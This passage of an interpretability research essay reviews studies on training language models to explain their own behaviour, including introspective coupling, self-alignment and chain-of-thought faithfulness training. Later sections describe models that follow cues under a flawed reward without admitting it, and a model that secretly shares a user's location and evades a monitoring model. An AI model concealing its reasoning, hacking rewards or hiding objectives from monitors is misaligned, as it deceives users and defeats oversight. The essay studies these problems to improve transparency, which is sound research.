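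They attribute this to something all the training examples have in common, which the model can represent all the time to lower its loss. To test this, they reset the activations along the difference to their original values. All three models they tried became worse at predicting the training data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

Training on the hint question fits this pattern closely, because every explanation answers the same question in the same format. This very likely leaves a constant shift in the activations, which could alter SAE readings even on prompts unrelated to hints. Mixing in unrelated text reduces the problem. In Minder, Slocum and colleagues' experiments, adding one unrelated sample for every ten training samples weakened the trace considerably, and with equal numbers the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. A penalty applied to general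 conversation would therefore probably help more here than Guo and colleagues' penalty on hint questions.

A circuit can also survive fine-tuning and gain new parts. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave models lists such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and asked what one of the boxes contained. In Llama-7B, they found 72 attention heads that could do the task as well as the whole model. They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions, replacing the output of each remaining head with its average.

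| Model | Fine-tuning | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy of the 72 heads | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, full fine-tuning | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random sets of heads the same size as the original 72-head circuit got almost nothing right. When Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuit again in the two arithmetic models, they found 175 heads, including most of the original 72. The original circuit was therefore still mostly correct, but it left out more than half of the heads. LoRA did not preserve the circuit noticeably better than full fine-tuning. Copying activations from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B also improved its accuracy, so the directions in those activations must have stayed similar enough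 for Llama-7B's later layers to use them.

None of these models had to describe its own answers. Explanation training acts more directly on the computation that produces a model's answers than arithmetic training does on how a model keeps track of boxes.

### Training a model to detect changes to its activations

The closest available comparison is a model trained to report on its own activations. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) add a vector for a concept, such as "London", to the residual stream about two-thirds of the way through the model. They then use LoRA to train the model to report whether a vector has been added and, if so, which concept it represents. On concepts absent from the training data, Gemma 2 9B's detection rate rose from 0% to 90.8%.

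Fonseca Rivera and Africa followed the added vectors through the trained Gemma's remaining layers. The vectors start out pointing in different directions, at an average angle of about 78 degrees to what the researchers call the detection direction. By the last layer, that average has fallen to about 41 degrees. A single linear formula predicts where a new concept's vector will end up, with a cosine similarity of 0.83 between prediction and result.

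With the adapter switched off, a formula of the same kind works almost as well, at 0.79, so the original model already carried such vectors forward in a regular way. But the directions it carried them in don't trigger detection in the trained model. Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that training redirected an existing pathway rather than building a new one. A description of the pathway from before training would therefore be wrong about where it now leads.

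One pathway survived the training, but the same Gemma model's scores fell from 73.9% to 51.1% on MMLU and from 82.8% to 13.0% on GSM8K, even though half of its training data was ordinary instruction-following. The damage seems avoidable, since *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports negligible losses on MMLU and Winogrande after similar training of smaller models.

The trained Gemma also responded differently to interventions. Adding vectors meant to push the model towards a wrong answer succeeded 39.6% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the original. The researchers made new vectors for each version, so these figures do not compare the effect of identical vectors. The results still suggest that explanations of what an intervention would do are especially likely to become outdated.

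Most features probably survive explanation training, perhaps with a small rotation or a constant shift, while existing pathways probably gain parts or lead somewhere new. Very small adapters can draw out explanations, which also fits the idea that much of the necessary machinery is already there. The largest changes are probably in the parts that the explanations draw on, because training pushes hardest on those parts, as it did in the two-weight network. That would make it harder to get explanations of the original model.

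### Whether self-prediction makes a network simpler

The idea that a network changes itself when it learns to describe itself is older than this work on language models. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained small networks to classify handwritten digits, photographs or film reviews. They gave each network extra outputs that had to predict the activations of one or more of its own layers. The loss was:

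loss = w_c · (classification loss) + (w_s / n) · (â − a)²

Here a is the n real activations, â is the network's predictions of them, and w_c and w_s set the importance of each task. Both a and â depend on the network's weights, so training can reduce the second term either by improving the predictions or by making the activations easier to predict.

The two-weight network shows the second route. If its report, v·h, has to match its current activation h instead of the fixed label 1, the loss is ½(v·h − h)². Starting again from w = 1 and v = 0.5, the derivative for w is h · (v − 1)² · x = 0.25. With the same step size of 0.4, w falls to 0.9, whereas with the fixed label it rose to 1.1. Shrinking the activation reduces the error, and if w fell to zero, the report would match the activation for any value of v.

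The classification task prevents this kind of collapse, but Premakumar and colleagues found that self-prediction still made the networks simpler. They removed the extra outputs before measuring so that the networks they compared had the same shape. The self-predicting networks had more tightly clustered weights in the final layer. Almost all of them also had a lower real log canonical threshold, an estimate of the effective number of parameters, and it generally fell further as the researchers put more emphasis on self-prediction. Accuracy mostly stayed the same or dropped slightly, although it rose a little on the film reviews. The smallest digit classifiers failed to learn their main task when the emphasis on self-prediction was too strong.

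These measures don't show which features changed, or whether a person would find the simpler networks easier to interpret. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) examines the same hypothesis in networks that learn to predict the state of their own attention. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) has a network predict how altering part of its structure would change its function, which is closer to the patching questions that Li and colleagues ask language models.

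The result may not carry over to language models trained on fixed explanations. The pressure toward simpler activations that Premakumar and colleagues describe depends on the prediction target changing as the network changes, but these labels are collected once from the original model. If the label is "the answer would change to B", simpler activations don't make it easier to predict unless they happen to be better evidence for B.

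## Which model the explanations describe

Guo and colleagues score each explanation twice to find out whether it describes the current model or the original. For the *Self* score, they run the current model with and without the hint, derive the correct explanation from its two answers, and count how often the model's explanation matches it exactly. For the *Orig* score, they compare the same explanations with those that are correct for the original model. The training labels also came from the original model, so Orig measures how well the model learned what its training rewarded.

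### Scoring each explanation twice

Suppose a model trained to explain itself explains its answers to 100 new hint questions. On 80 of them, it behaves as the original model did, and 72 of its explanations are correct. On the other 20, it behaves differently from the original model, so the correct explanation is different too. Of its explanations for those 20, 15 fit its current behaviour, three fit the original model's behaviour and two fit neither.

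| | Questions | Explanation fits current model | Explanation fits original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two models behave alike | 80 | 72 | 72 |
| The two models differ | 20 | 15 | 3 |
| All questions | 100 | 87 (Self = 87%) | 75 (Orig = 75%) |

The 72 correct explanations in the first row count towards both scores, so the whole gap of 12 points comes from the 20 questions where the models differ. An Orig of 75% doesn't show that the model describes the original fairly well, because 72 of the 75 correct explanations would be just as correct if the model described only itself.

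The size of the gap also depends on how often the models differ. If they differed on 40 questions, and the explanations fitted the current model on 24 and the original on 12, the gap would again be 12 points, but the explanations would fit the current model in only 60% of the disagreements instead of 75%. That percentage is therefore a better guide than the gap to which model the explanations describe.

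A study that checks explanations only against its training labels reports Orig. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) criticises this practice in work on self-prediction, where a model learns to predict its own behaviour. After fine-tuning, every model it tested was far better at predicting its own acquiescence, or tendency to agree, but the fine-tuning had also changed that tendency. The paper argues for measuring the behaviour again after training and scoring the predictions against the new measurement.

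### The main result

Guo and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B for each of their three tasks, with the KL penalty. Self was higher than Orig on held-out questions in all three tasks, at about 88% versus 78.5% for hints. Where the correct explanations for the two models differed, the trained model's explanation matched its own current behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. The model had received no labels based on that behaviour.

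They call this *introspective coupling*. The result is surprising because the loss penalizes explanations that fit the current model wherever the two models differ on a training question.

The hint result is based on fairly few questions. The two models gave the same pair of answers on roughly 80% of the 1,400 or so held-out questions, so the correct explanation could differ between the models on at most about 280. That is still enough to distinguish 79% from an even split.

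The figure for refusals is weaker, for at least two possible reasons. First, the researchers sample a free-form reply and have another model judge whether it is a refusal, so two samples from the same model could easily be judged differently. Some of the apparent disagreements between the original and current models may therefore be noise that no explanation could predict. Second, the training data contained hardly any cases where removing the user's role turned an answer into a refusal, and the model never learned to give that explanation.

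Without the penalty, the result reversed, and the explanations fitted the original model better than the current one on all three tasks. The model had learned its training labels, but its behaviour had moved away from what they described.

The two-weight network from earlier suggests why the penalty might matter so much. Its report is v·h and its answer is 2h, so the report equals half the answer whenever v is 1. Training with the penalty ends with v at 1. If other training then raised w from 1 to 1.2, the answer would become 2.4 and the report 1.2. That report would be correct for the changed network but wrong for the original.

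Without the penalty, training ends with w at 1.19 and v at 0.84. The report is then 16% below the network's own answer, and it stays 16% below if w changes again. The report describes the original network because training has adjusted v to offset the drift in w.

Something similar may happen in Qwen. The penalty keeps most of the labels consistent with the model's own answers to the training questions, so the model can learn to base its explanations on those answers. It then does the same on held-out questions, including those where its answers have drifted. In the patching experiment described earlier, the activations that affected the answer also affected the explanation much more consistently in the regularised model, which fits this account.

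Coupling is useful to a developer who needs to explain the current model, but it makes the explanations less accurate about the original model wherever training has changed the answers.

### Whether the new behaviour is easier to explain

Self could also exceed Orig if training made the model's behaviour simpler. A model that always ignored hints, for example, could explain itself perfectly by always saying "would not change".

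Guo and colleagues rule out this extreme case. They calculate an F1 score for each verdict, which is high only if the model finds most of the cases where that verdict is correct and rarely gives it when it is wrong. Both scores were above 88% when measured against the current model's behaviour. A model that always gave the same verdict would score zero for the other verdict.

The behaviour might still have become easier to explain in some less obvious way. The researchers tested this by training a fresh copy of the original Qwen3-8B on the first trained model's explanations and answers. If the new behaviour were easier to explain, this second model should have learned to explain it better than the first had learned to explain the original's. Both scored 78.5% on these tasks. The first model scored about 88% on its own behaviour, nearly ten points higher than the second model, which had been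 trained to explain that behaviour.

The second model's behaviour also drifted from the behaviour it was learning to explain, and its explanations again matched its own behaviour better than that of the model that supplied the labels. This amounts to a small replication with a new source of labels.

Such controls are necessary because simpler or more typical behaviour can look like self-knowledge. *Strangers to Themselves* found this on DiscrimEval, a benchmark that tests for discrimination in decisions about people. After fine-tuning, models described their own behaviour more accurately, but the average behaviour of a pool of models also predicted theirs better. Fine-tuning had made the models more typical, so only improvement beyond that effect could count as self-knowledge.

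Guo and colleagues repeated the main hint experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Self was higher than Orig in all four, so the effect is not peculiar to one model. They used the penalty each time, so they didn't test whether these models also need it.

### How closely the labels must fit

Guo and colleagues propose that coupling depends on how well the training labels match the current model's behaviour throughout training. The labels may come from the original model or even a different one, as long as most of them remain true of the model being trained.

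The first test varies the strength of the penalty, λ. Self overtakes Orig at a λ of about 0.005 and stays ahead at every higher value tested. The behavioural match also rises steeply around the same value. But the penalty keeps the current model close to both the original model and its labels, so the test can't show which of the two matters.

To separate them, the researchers recomputed the labels from the current model at every training step and replaced a fixed share with random wrong answers. Self was higher than Orig when at least 70% of the labels were correct. At 60% or less, both scores collapsed. The current model's behaviour matched the original's about 50% of the time throughout, so the model could learn to explain itself without staying close to the original.

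This is good evidence that closeness to the original isn't necessary, but the 70% threshold is less informative than it looks. The correct labels in this test describe the current model, so any model that learns from them should score higher on Self than on Orig. The threshold measures how much random error the training could tolerate, which may differ from how outdated a fixed set of labels can become before the training fails.

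The threshold also depends on the learning rate. At the usual rate, even frequent wrong labels did little damage to the explanations, so the researchers had to use a rate five times higher to see a difference between the conditions.

The third test uses the runs with labels from Llama-3.1-8B. At every mixture of Qwen's and Llama's labels, the trained model's explanations matched its own behaviour better than that of either original model. With only Llama's labels, the match with its own behaviour (Self) fell from 88% to 69%, so another model's labels were usable but considerably worse.

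This result is hard to reconcile with a general threshold of 70%, because only 53% of Llama's labels agree with the original Qwen's. The lower learning rate may explain this. Llama's labels may also do less harm than random errors, since two competent models probably agree on most of the easier questions.

A plausible reason Qwen would learn to describe itself from Llama's labels is that reporting its own answer matches about half of them and requires no knowledge of Llama. To do better, Qwen would have to learn where Llama's answers differ from its own, which is probably much harder. If so, Qwen learns from the labels what kind of thing to report, but the content of its reports comes from its own computation.

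In her essay *Introspective Interpretability*, Belinda Li, the lead author of the patching and feature-description study, describes three ways to deal with labels that go out of date. A developer can recompute them continuously, recompute them periodically, or keep the original labels and "hope behavior doesn't shift too dramatically". In these results, the third option seems to work for hint questions under full fine-tuning if a penalty limits the drift. That helps explain why Zeng and colleagues saw no significant benefit from refreshing their labels, although they used LoRA, where the evidence for coupling is mixed.

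### Evidence against this account

Guo and colleagues found that LoRA produced coupling only at higher ranks. At ranks of 32, 64 and 80, Self was no higher than Orig and sometimes slightly lower. Self was higher at rank 96, and the gap widened up to rank 256, the highest they tried. This suggests that agreement with the labels isn't all that matters. If it were, LoRA should produce coupling easily, because it changes the model's answers less than full fine-tuning does.

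Less drift means fewer disagreements, which would make any gap smaller. But if the explanations at low ranks mostly described the current model, a small positive gap should remain, and none did. Perhaps a narrow adapter has too little capacity to connect the explanations to the computation behind the answers, and instead learns cruder cues about which questions a hint is likely to affect, but no one has tested this. The successful run on Qwen3-32B used LoRA at rank 128, which is above the rank at which the gap appeared in the smaller model.

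This is a practical problem because LoRA takes fewer computing resources and is the more common way to train such models. A low-rank adapter may limit the drift and so keep most of the original labels true, but the developer can't assume the explanations will be right in the cases that do change.

The learning rate is the other counterexample. The gap between Self and Orig grew with the learning rate, from no gap at the lowest of the six rates to the widest gap at the highest. Coupling should have weakened, because a higher rate produced more drift and therefore worse agreement with the labels.

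Both scores fell as the rate rose, and the gap grew because Orig fell faster, so the wider gap doesn't mean the explanations got better. Part of the growth may have come from the two models differing on more questions. As in the example with 40 disagreements instead of 20, more disagreements produce a larger gap even when the preference for the current model stays the same. The researchers report the overall scores for these runs but not the share of disagreements in which the explanation fitted the current model, so we can't tell whether that preference became stronger or weaker.

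However, the counting argument only partly defends their account. If poor agreement with the labels destroyed coupling, the explanations should have stopped favouring the current model at the highest learning rates, and the gap should have been zero or negative however many disagreements there were. Guo and colleagues treat this as an open problem and suggest that a large learning rate may push the explanations to use the mechanisms the model already uses to answer, no matter how far the answers have drifted.

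Guo and colleagues seem to have become more cautious about their own explanation. Their abstract for ICML, a machine learning conference, says that coupling occurs "only when" the labels remain sufficiently similar to the model's behaviour. In the full paper, they drop "only" and call their account incomplete. Agreement between the labels and the model's behaviour probably matters, since the penalty and relabelling experiments both suggest it does, but it is neither sufficient at low LoRA ranks nor clearly necessary at high learning rates.

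### Behaviour learned from other data

The drift described so far is a side effect of explanation training. Developers usually train a model on many kinds of data at once, and some of that data is meant to change its behaviour. Guo and colleagues therefore tested whether explanations would reflect changes caused by other training.

The researchers first invented multiple-choice questions about nonsense science, so the model could have no prior knowledge of them. One asks which "microphase label" the "Lomar schema" assigns to a "sorvian crystal specimen", and offers four made-up words as answers. During training, the model learned to explain its answers to ordinary hint questions. It separately learned particular answers to the nonsense questions, but never saw explanations of those answers.

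The trained model still explained its behaviour on those nonsense questions correctly 90.5% of the time. A model given the same explanation training but never shown the nonsense questions explained this behaviour no better than chance, so the trained model's explanations must have depended on the new answers.

The score was 79.8% on a further set of nonsense questions that neither kind of training had included. The model had no learned answer to these questions, so it almost always followed the hint. The hint was a random letter that matched the model's unhinted choice about a quarter of the time, so removing it would change the answer in about 75% of cases. To give a correct explanation, the model had to state the letter it would have chosen without the hint. Those choices were spread almost evenly over the four letters, so always naming the same letter wouldn't have worked.

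Models may learn to predict some of their own behavior without being trained to explain themselves. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to 500 prompts with randomly assigned words. The model also learned to give the assigned words when asked questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", which had not appeared in training. The test was fairly easy, because the researchers restricted the model's output to the 50 possible words. Still, the result suggests that training a model to give an answer can also teach it to predict that answer.

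A model trained on the answers but not on any explanations would be a useful control for the nonsense questions, but Guo and colleagues don't report one. Still, the untrained model had trouble with the answer template, which suggests that explanation training at least taught the model how to express what it could predict.

They then tried four more realistic mixtures:

- hint explanations with WildChat conversations
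- hint explanations with conversations that another model had rewritten to sound warmer, a kind of training known to make models more sycophantic
- refusal explanations with FineWeb text
- refusal explanations with harmful requests and blunt refusals, which differ from Qwen's usual long-winded ones

All four mixtures changed the model's behaviour despite the penalty, and in all four its explanations fitted its current behaviour better than they fitted the original model's. The current model also explained its current behaviour better than a model that had received only the explanation training did. If the current model had got a good Self score by explaining only the behaviour that hadn't changed, the model with only the explanation training should have done just as well.

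This could make explanations useful for noticing unintended effects of training. For example, if training on warm conversations made a model more easily swayed by hints, its explanations might reveal the change without anyone recomputing the labels. But explanations can reveal a change only if the model has learned to express it, and the refusal model had never learned to output the explanation that removing a role would lead it to refuse.

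### Changing the behaviour afterwards

In all of these experiments, the model was still learning to explain itself while its behaviour changed. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) had earlier tested whether a model's self-predictions would reflect changes made after this training had ended. They first fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, then fine-tuned them again, with no examples of self-prediction, to change those answers.

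The changed model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. GPT-4 gave a similar result, but the effect was weak in GPT-3.5. These accuracies are much lower than those on the hint questions, but the tasks are too different to compare directly.

When Binder and colleagues used more examples to train the model on the new behaviour, it lost the ability to predict its own answers. This may be ordinary forgetting, since nothing in the second stage rewarded accurate predictions. Continuing the explanation training alongside the other data, as in the four mixtures, would probably reduce the problem. The comparison suggests that developers should be more cautious about a model's explanations if it has had a lot of further training since it was last trained to give them.

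The two studies also differ on sycophancy. Binder and colleagues found that models predicted their own sycophancy no better than other models did, whereas models in the hint experiment had an advantage of nearly ten points. Direct training on thousands of hint questions may explain the difference. If so, the ability may not carry over readily to other kinds of explanation. Guo and colleagues say they trained and tested each of their models on a single task.

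Neither study shows that the model observes its own workings. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) distinguish two requirements for introspection in a strong sense. The first is *privileged access*, which means that a report depends on the model's internal states in a way that the input alone could not reproduce. The second is that the model represents something about those states, such as the fact that it guessed an answer. They argue that the self-prediction results could meet the first requirement without the second, because a model could simulate the answer it would give and report that.

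*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets this kind of research similarly. According to the paper, models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling other models because they have access to their own learned abstractions, but it doesn't treat the results as evidence that models are explicitly aware of how they process information.

Simulation would explain the hint results fairly well. The model could work through the question with its current weights, ignoring the hint, and report the result as what it would answer without the hint. If training had changed those weights, the simulated answer would change too, without anyone supplying a new label. This would be enough for a developer who wants to know how a hint affects the current model.

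### Whether descriptions of features and circuits would follow

In her essay, Li separates descriptions of a model's behaviour from descriptions of its mechanisms, such as features, circuits and parameters. The Self and Orig results above all concern behaviour, specifically whether a model can describe how part of its input affects its answer. They don't show that if the model changed, its descriptions of its features or circuits would also change to match.

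Simulation may not help a model explain its features. A model can work out its answer to a question by processing the question, but processing a text about Paris does not by itself produce a statement that some direction represents city names. To produce that statement, the model would have to connect the direction to a description in words. If training rotated the direction or split the feature in two, that connection would have to change too, and the hint experiments don't test whether it does.

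Li and colleagues' feature and patching experiments can't settle this either, because they held the target model fixed and so had no changed target to calculate a Self score against.

For patching, researchers could fairly easily measure whether explanations describe the original model or the trained one. They could repeat the same patches in the trained model, find those that now have a different effect, and check whether the explanations match the new effect or the old one. The explanations might well match the new effect, because a model that receives the patched activation could perhaps simulate its effect on the output. Patching would also be a demanding test, since Fonseca Rivera and Africa's results suggest that training can considerably change how a model responds to interventions.

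Features would be harder to test. The researchers would first have to decide which direction in the current model, if any, counts as the old feature, and then describe it again. Automated descriptions are often wrong even for a model that hasn't changed, so the new description might differ from the old one only because of labelling errors. The researchers could estimate this noise by describing each feature of the original model twice. They could then test the explanations only on features whose descriptions changed clearly more between models than between those two attempts.

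## When behaviour is changed to fit the explanation

Suppose a model reports that it ignores hints but follows many of them. Training can remove the mismatch by teaching the model either to report that hints sway it or to ignore them, which makes its original claim true. The behavioural drift described so far was a side effect of explanation training, but here a change in behaviour can itself earn the reward.

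### When the objective rewards only agreement

In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should train language models for consistency between their outputs. They write such objectives with a function φ that scores several inputs and outputs together. In its simplest form, φ is 0 if the outputs are consistent and −1 if they aren't. The goal of training is to raise the average of φ. One of the outputs can be the model's description of its own behaviour.

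For the hint example, let b be the probability that the model follows a hint and r the probability that it says it does. If the two are independent, then:

average φ = −[b(1 − r) + (1 − b)r]

The average score has derivative 2b − 1 with respect to r and 2r − 1 with respect to b. Suppose the model follows 90% of hints (b = 0.9) but admits it 20% of the time (r = 0.2). The average score is then −0.74, and the derivatives are 0.8 for r and −0.6 for b. The objective therefore pushes the model to admit using hints more often and, three-quarters as strongly, to follow fewer of them.

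If each step changes both probabilities by 0.1 times their derivatives, hint-following falls to about 74% while admissions rise. Once admissions pass 50%, hint-following rises again until the model follows every hint and always admits it. If the model had started by admitting to hint-following only 5% of the time, the same training would have made it ignore every hint and say so. Both outcomes get a perfect score of 0, and which one the training reaches depends on whether the behaviour or the claim was more firmly fixed at the start.

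A developer can choose whether training changes the explanation or the behaviour by holding one of them fixed. Guo and colleagues take their labels from the original model, so the explanations are trained to match that model's behaviour. A second term in the loss, which Pres and colleagues recommend to rule out trivial solutions, can also determine which one changes. A KL penalty limits changes in behaviour, so most of the change has to be in the explanation. The behaviour is more likely to change if the term rewards correct answers, because following a wrong hint then lowers the reward.

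### The case for changing the behaviour

Pres and colleagues call the first route self-description and the second self-alignment. Part of their case for self-alignment is that models' explanations often describe better behaviour than the models show. Most developers would rather have a model that ignores misleading hints than one that follows them and reports doing so, and the model's explanation already describes the behaviour they want.

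Li and colleagues end their study with a similar suggestion. Because a model's explanation may be "normatively correct even if inaccurate", fine-tuning the behaviour to match it could improve the model without a large dataset of human preferences. The two papers share several authors, so these suggestions are closer to one group's proposal than to two independent ones.

Some existing training works this way. In one of Pres and colleagues' examples, a model summarises a Reddit post and then grades its own summary. Training maximises g · log p(s | x), where x is the post, s the summary and g the grade. The grade is treated as a fixed number, so the gradient comes from the summary. This can improve the summaries only if the model is better at judging them than at writing them.

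Developers can also use the two routes in sequence. Pres and colleagues propose training a model to write prompts that would make it break a given rule, then running the prompts to see whether it does. Writing these prompts is a form of self-description, because a successful prompt correctly predicts one of the model's failures. The developer can then train the model to refuse those prompts. The researchers conjecture that each kind of training will help the other, since well-behaved models should be easier to explain and explainable models easier to control.

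But consistency doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Pres and colleagues cite work by Africa and Mani (2026) in which consistency training made sycophancy worse in models built to study such flaws. They warn that a model might avoid contradicting itself by becoming too cautious to be useful. They therefore suggest combining consistency training with a reward for helpfulness or a limit on how far the model drifts.

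I think the more basic difficulty for anyone who wants to understand the model is that self-alignment uses the explanation as an instruction. Someone has to decide that the claim describes good behaviour before training the model on it. That is easy for "I ignore misleading hints", but the developer doesn't learn from the training whether the claim was true.

### What an auditor loses

An auditor may need to know what the earlier model did, perhaps because people have relied on its answers for months. Suppose hints changed that model's answers to 50 of 100 questions, but it always claimed that its answer would stay the same without the hint. If training worked perfectly, the two routes would produce these results:

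| | Explanations that fit the current model (Self) | Explanations that fit the original model (Orig) | Behavioural match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Model learns to admit following hints | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Model learns to ignore hints | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Self rises to 100% either way, so it can't show whether training changed the explanations or the behaviour. In the last row, the explanations haven't changed. If the auditor asks whether hints swayed the earlier answers, the model still gives the false account. Worse, if the auditor checks that account by running the hint experiment on the current model, the result will seem to confirm it.

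A developer can avoid most of this loss by keeping a copy of the original weights, so that the auditor can run the experiment on them. It also helps to train the model to admit its use of hints before correcting the problem, because the developer then learns how common the problem is. Correcting it first may leave no record that it existed.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts other answers

Methods that aim only to make a model's explanations more accurate can also change its behaviour. This is especially likely when the explanation is the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before its answer. The answer depends on that reasoning, so training the model to write different reasoning can change how it reaches the answer.

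Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train a model by rewarding reasoning that lets a second model, the simulator, predict how the first would answer a different question. In their main experiments, the original question includes a cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion about the answer, and the simulator predicts what the model would answer if the cue were removed. The training is meant to make the model reveal when it relies on the cue, whether or not relying on it is justified.

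The researchers run the model on both versions of each question. If its reasoning misleads the simulator, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning to state the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts to produce a version that works. They repeat the process for up to six rounds and collect new answers each time, so the training data keeps up with the changing model. Leaving out a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, the loss is:

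loss = −R · log p(r⁺, a⁺ | x) − 0.4 · R · log(1 − p(r⁻, a⁻ | x))

Here x is the question, r⁺ and a⁺ are reasoning and an answer that allow a correct prediction, and r⁻ and a⁻ are reasoning and an answer that don't. R is the example's weight. Both terms include the answer, so the gradient comes from the answer as well as the reasoning.

R is 5 when seeing the reasoning as well as the answer, rather than the answer alone, changes the simulator's prediction from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The reasoning mostly corrects the prediction when the model has followed the cue, because the simulator rarely guesses this without being told. Giving these cases more weight therefore teaches the model both to admit the cue's influence and to give the cued answer.

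Hase and Potts noticed this and chose the weight partly to control it. The weight was meant to reward better explanations, but it also affects how often the model follows cues. At a weight of 5, that rate stays roughly constant in sufficiently large models. A higher weight can make the model follow cues more often, and at a lower weight the simulator can become more accurate while the model follows fewer cues. Hase and Potts also add many of the model's own responses to the uncued questions to the training data, to keep its answers without cues stable.

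The method works well on cues. With gpt-oss-120b on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the trained model's simulator detected 87% of the answers that a cue had changed, up from 12% before training, with false alarms below 3%. Hase and Potts also found that ordinary accuracy usually changed by only one or two points. When they trained the model on school science questions, its accuracy on a separate set of harder science and engineering questions went from 90.2% to 90.1%, though individual answers can change while overall accuracy stays the same.

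One of their examples shows how hard it can be to tell what the new reasoning describes. A woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model reasons that the matter is minor and answers no. After training, it still answers no. It now reasons that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would normally say yes, but that it will defer to her opinion.

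The new reasoning correctly indicates that the model would answer yes without her opinion. But it doesn't show that the original model internally reached "yes" and then changed its answer. The trained model writes out those steps, so the account may be accurate because the model has learned to follow it.

In a second set of experiments, a language model writes related questions, for example by asking for the least of something instead of the most. Training raised the simulator's accuracy by only about two points on average. On two of the four datasets, moral judgements and law questions, the gain came from the answers instead of the reasoning. A simulator that never saw the reasoning also became more accurate on these datasets, which means the model's answers had become more predictable. The reward was meant to improve the explanations, but part of the increase in reward came from changes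 in the model's behaviour.

### Admitting the cue or ignoring it

In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) compare the two routes directly, using Llama-3.1-8B. Their own method, verbalization fine-tuning (VFT), trains the model to mention when it uses a cue. They start with questions where a cue changed the model's answer but the reasoning didn't mention it. They then take the model's reasoning from the run without the cue and have Claude Sonnet 4 edit it to cite the cue and switch to the cued answer.

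VFT uses ordinary supervised training, without a reward. The model trains on the edited reasoning and the final answer, so it practises giving the cued answer as well as explaining it. The cue did change the original model's answer, as the edited reasoning indicates, but that reasoning doesn't show how, because most of it comes from a run without the cue.

The comparison method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), pairs the cued question with the unedited reasoning from the run without the cue, so the model learns to answer as though the cue weren't there. Both methods train on two kinds of cue, and the main results are for five other kinds.

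Turpin and colleagues then trained each model with reinforcement learning, using a deliberately flawed reward. On 90% of the questions, a cue pointed to a wrong answer, and the model earned the reward by giving that answer. Each pair of figures in the table shows the result before and after this stage. "No earlier training" means the model had neither VFT nor BCT.

| | No earlier training | VFT | BCT |
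|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cue-driven answers that admit the cue | 8% → 11% | 43% → 94% | 4% → 1% |
| Answers that follow the cue | 10% → over 99% | slightly over 10% → over 99% | 2.5% → over 99% |
| Answers that follow the cue without admitting it | 9% → 88% | 6% → 6% | 2.5% → 99% |
| Accuracy on questions without cues | 73% → 65% | 70% → 63% | 71% → 60% |

Before training with the flawed reward, changing the behaviour looks better, because the BCT model is the least likely to follow a cue without mentioning it. But training with the flawed reward completely undoes the effect of BCT, and the model then follows the cues while almost never mentioning them. The VFT model follows them just as often but usually mentions them.

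The test favours VFT because the later training rewards the model for following cues and doesn't penalise it for admitting that it did. If that training had rewarded only correct answers, the benefit of BCT might well have lasted. The 94% also partly reflects a habit of attributing answers to the cue, which is almost always correct by the end because cues then determine nearly every answer.

Turpin and colleagues checked this earlier in training, when some cues still didn't change the model's answers. They averaged how often the model reported a cue's influence when there was one and how often it didn't when there was none, so guessing would score 50%. The VFT model started at 68%, peaked at 77% and fell to 57% as it began to report the cue's influence nearly every time. Its explanations were therefore informative for part of training but became less so as its behaviour changed.

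### Reports given after the answer

A report that comes after an answer can't influence that answer. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, use this order to train GPT-4.1 to admit mistakes. They wrote two short conversations for each of 385 school-level questions, one where the model answers correctly and one where it answers falsely. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly.

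The model was trained on both replies, including the false answers in the first, although the loss could have been applied only to the second. Training on the false answers deliberately lowers the model's accuracy on such questions, to create mistakes for it to admit.

The researchers then tested the model on longer tasks with a secret objective. In one, it had to plan a day trip for a user while secretly sharing the user's location. The prompt told the model to keep the objective confidential, and the original model denied having one whenever the researchers asked. The trained model almost always admitted to a secret objective when it had one and rarely claimed one when it didn't, with an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1.

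The training made the model's reports more honest but did not clearly change the behaviour they described. The model completed its secret objectives and avoided detection by a monitoring model about as often as before, with no significant difference.

The comparison could easily have missed a moderate change, though, because each task and condition had only 20 runs. If the original model succeeded in 60% of its runs on a task, a difference of less than about 30 percentage points would not be statistically significant. The admissions also describe the secret instructions in the prompt, whether or not the model managed to carry them out, so the result is weaker evidence that a model can report what it actually did.

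In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) use reinforcement learning to train a model to report on its own answers. After the model answers, they ask it for a confession, an account of how well the answer complied with the letter and spirit of its instructions. The confession's reward depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the answer's reward.

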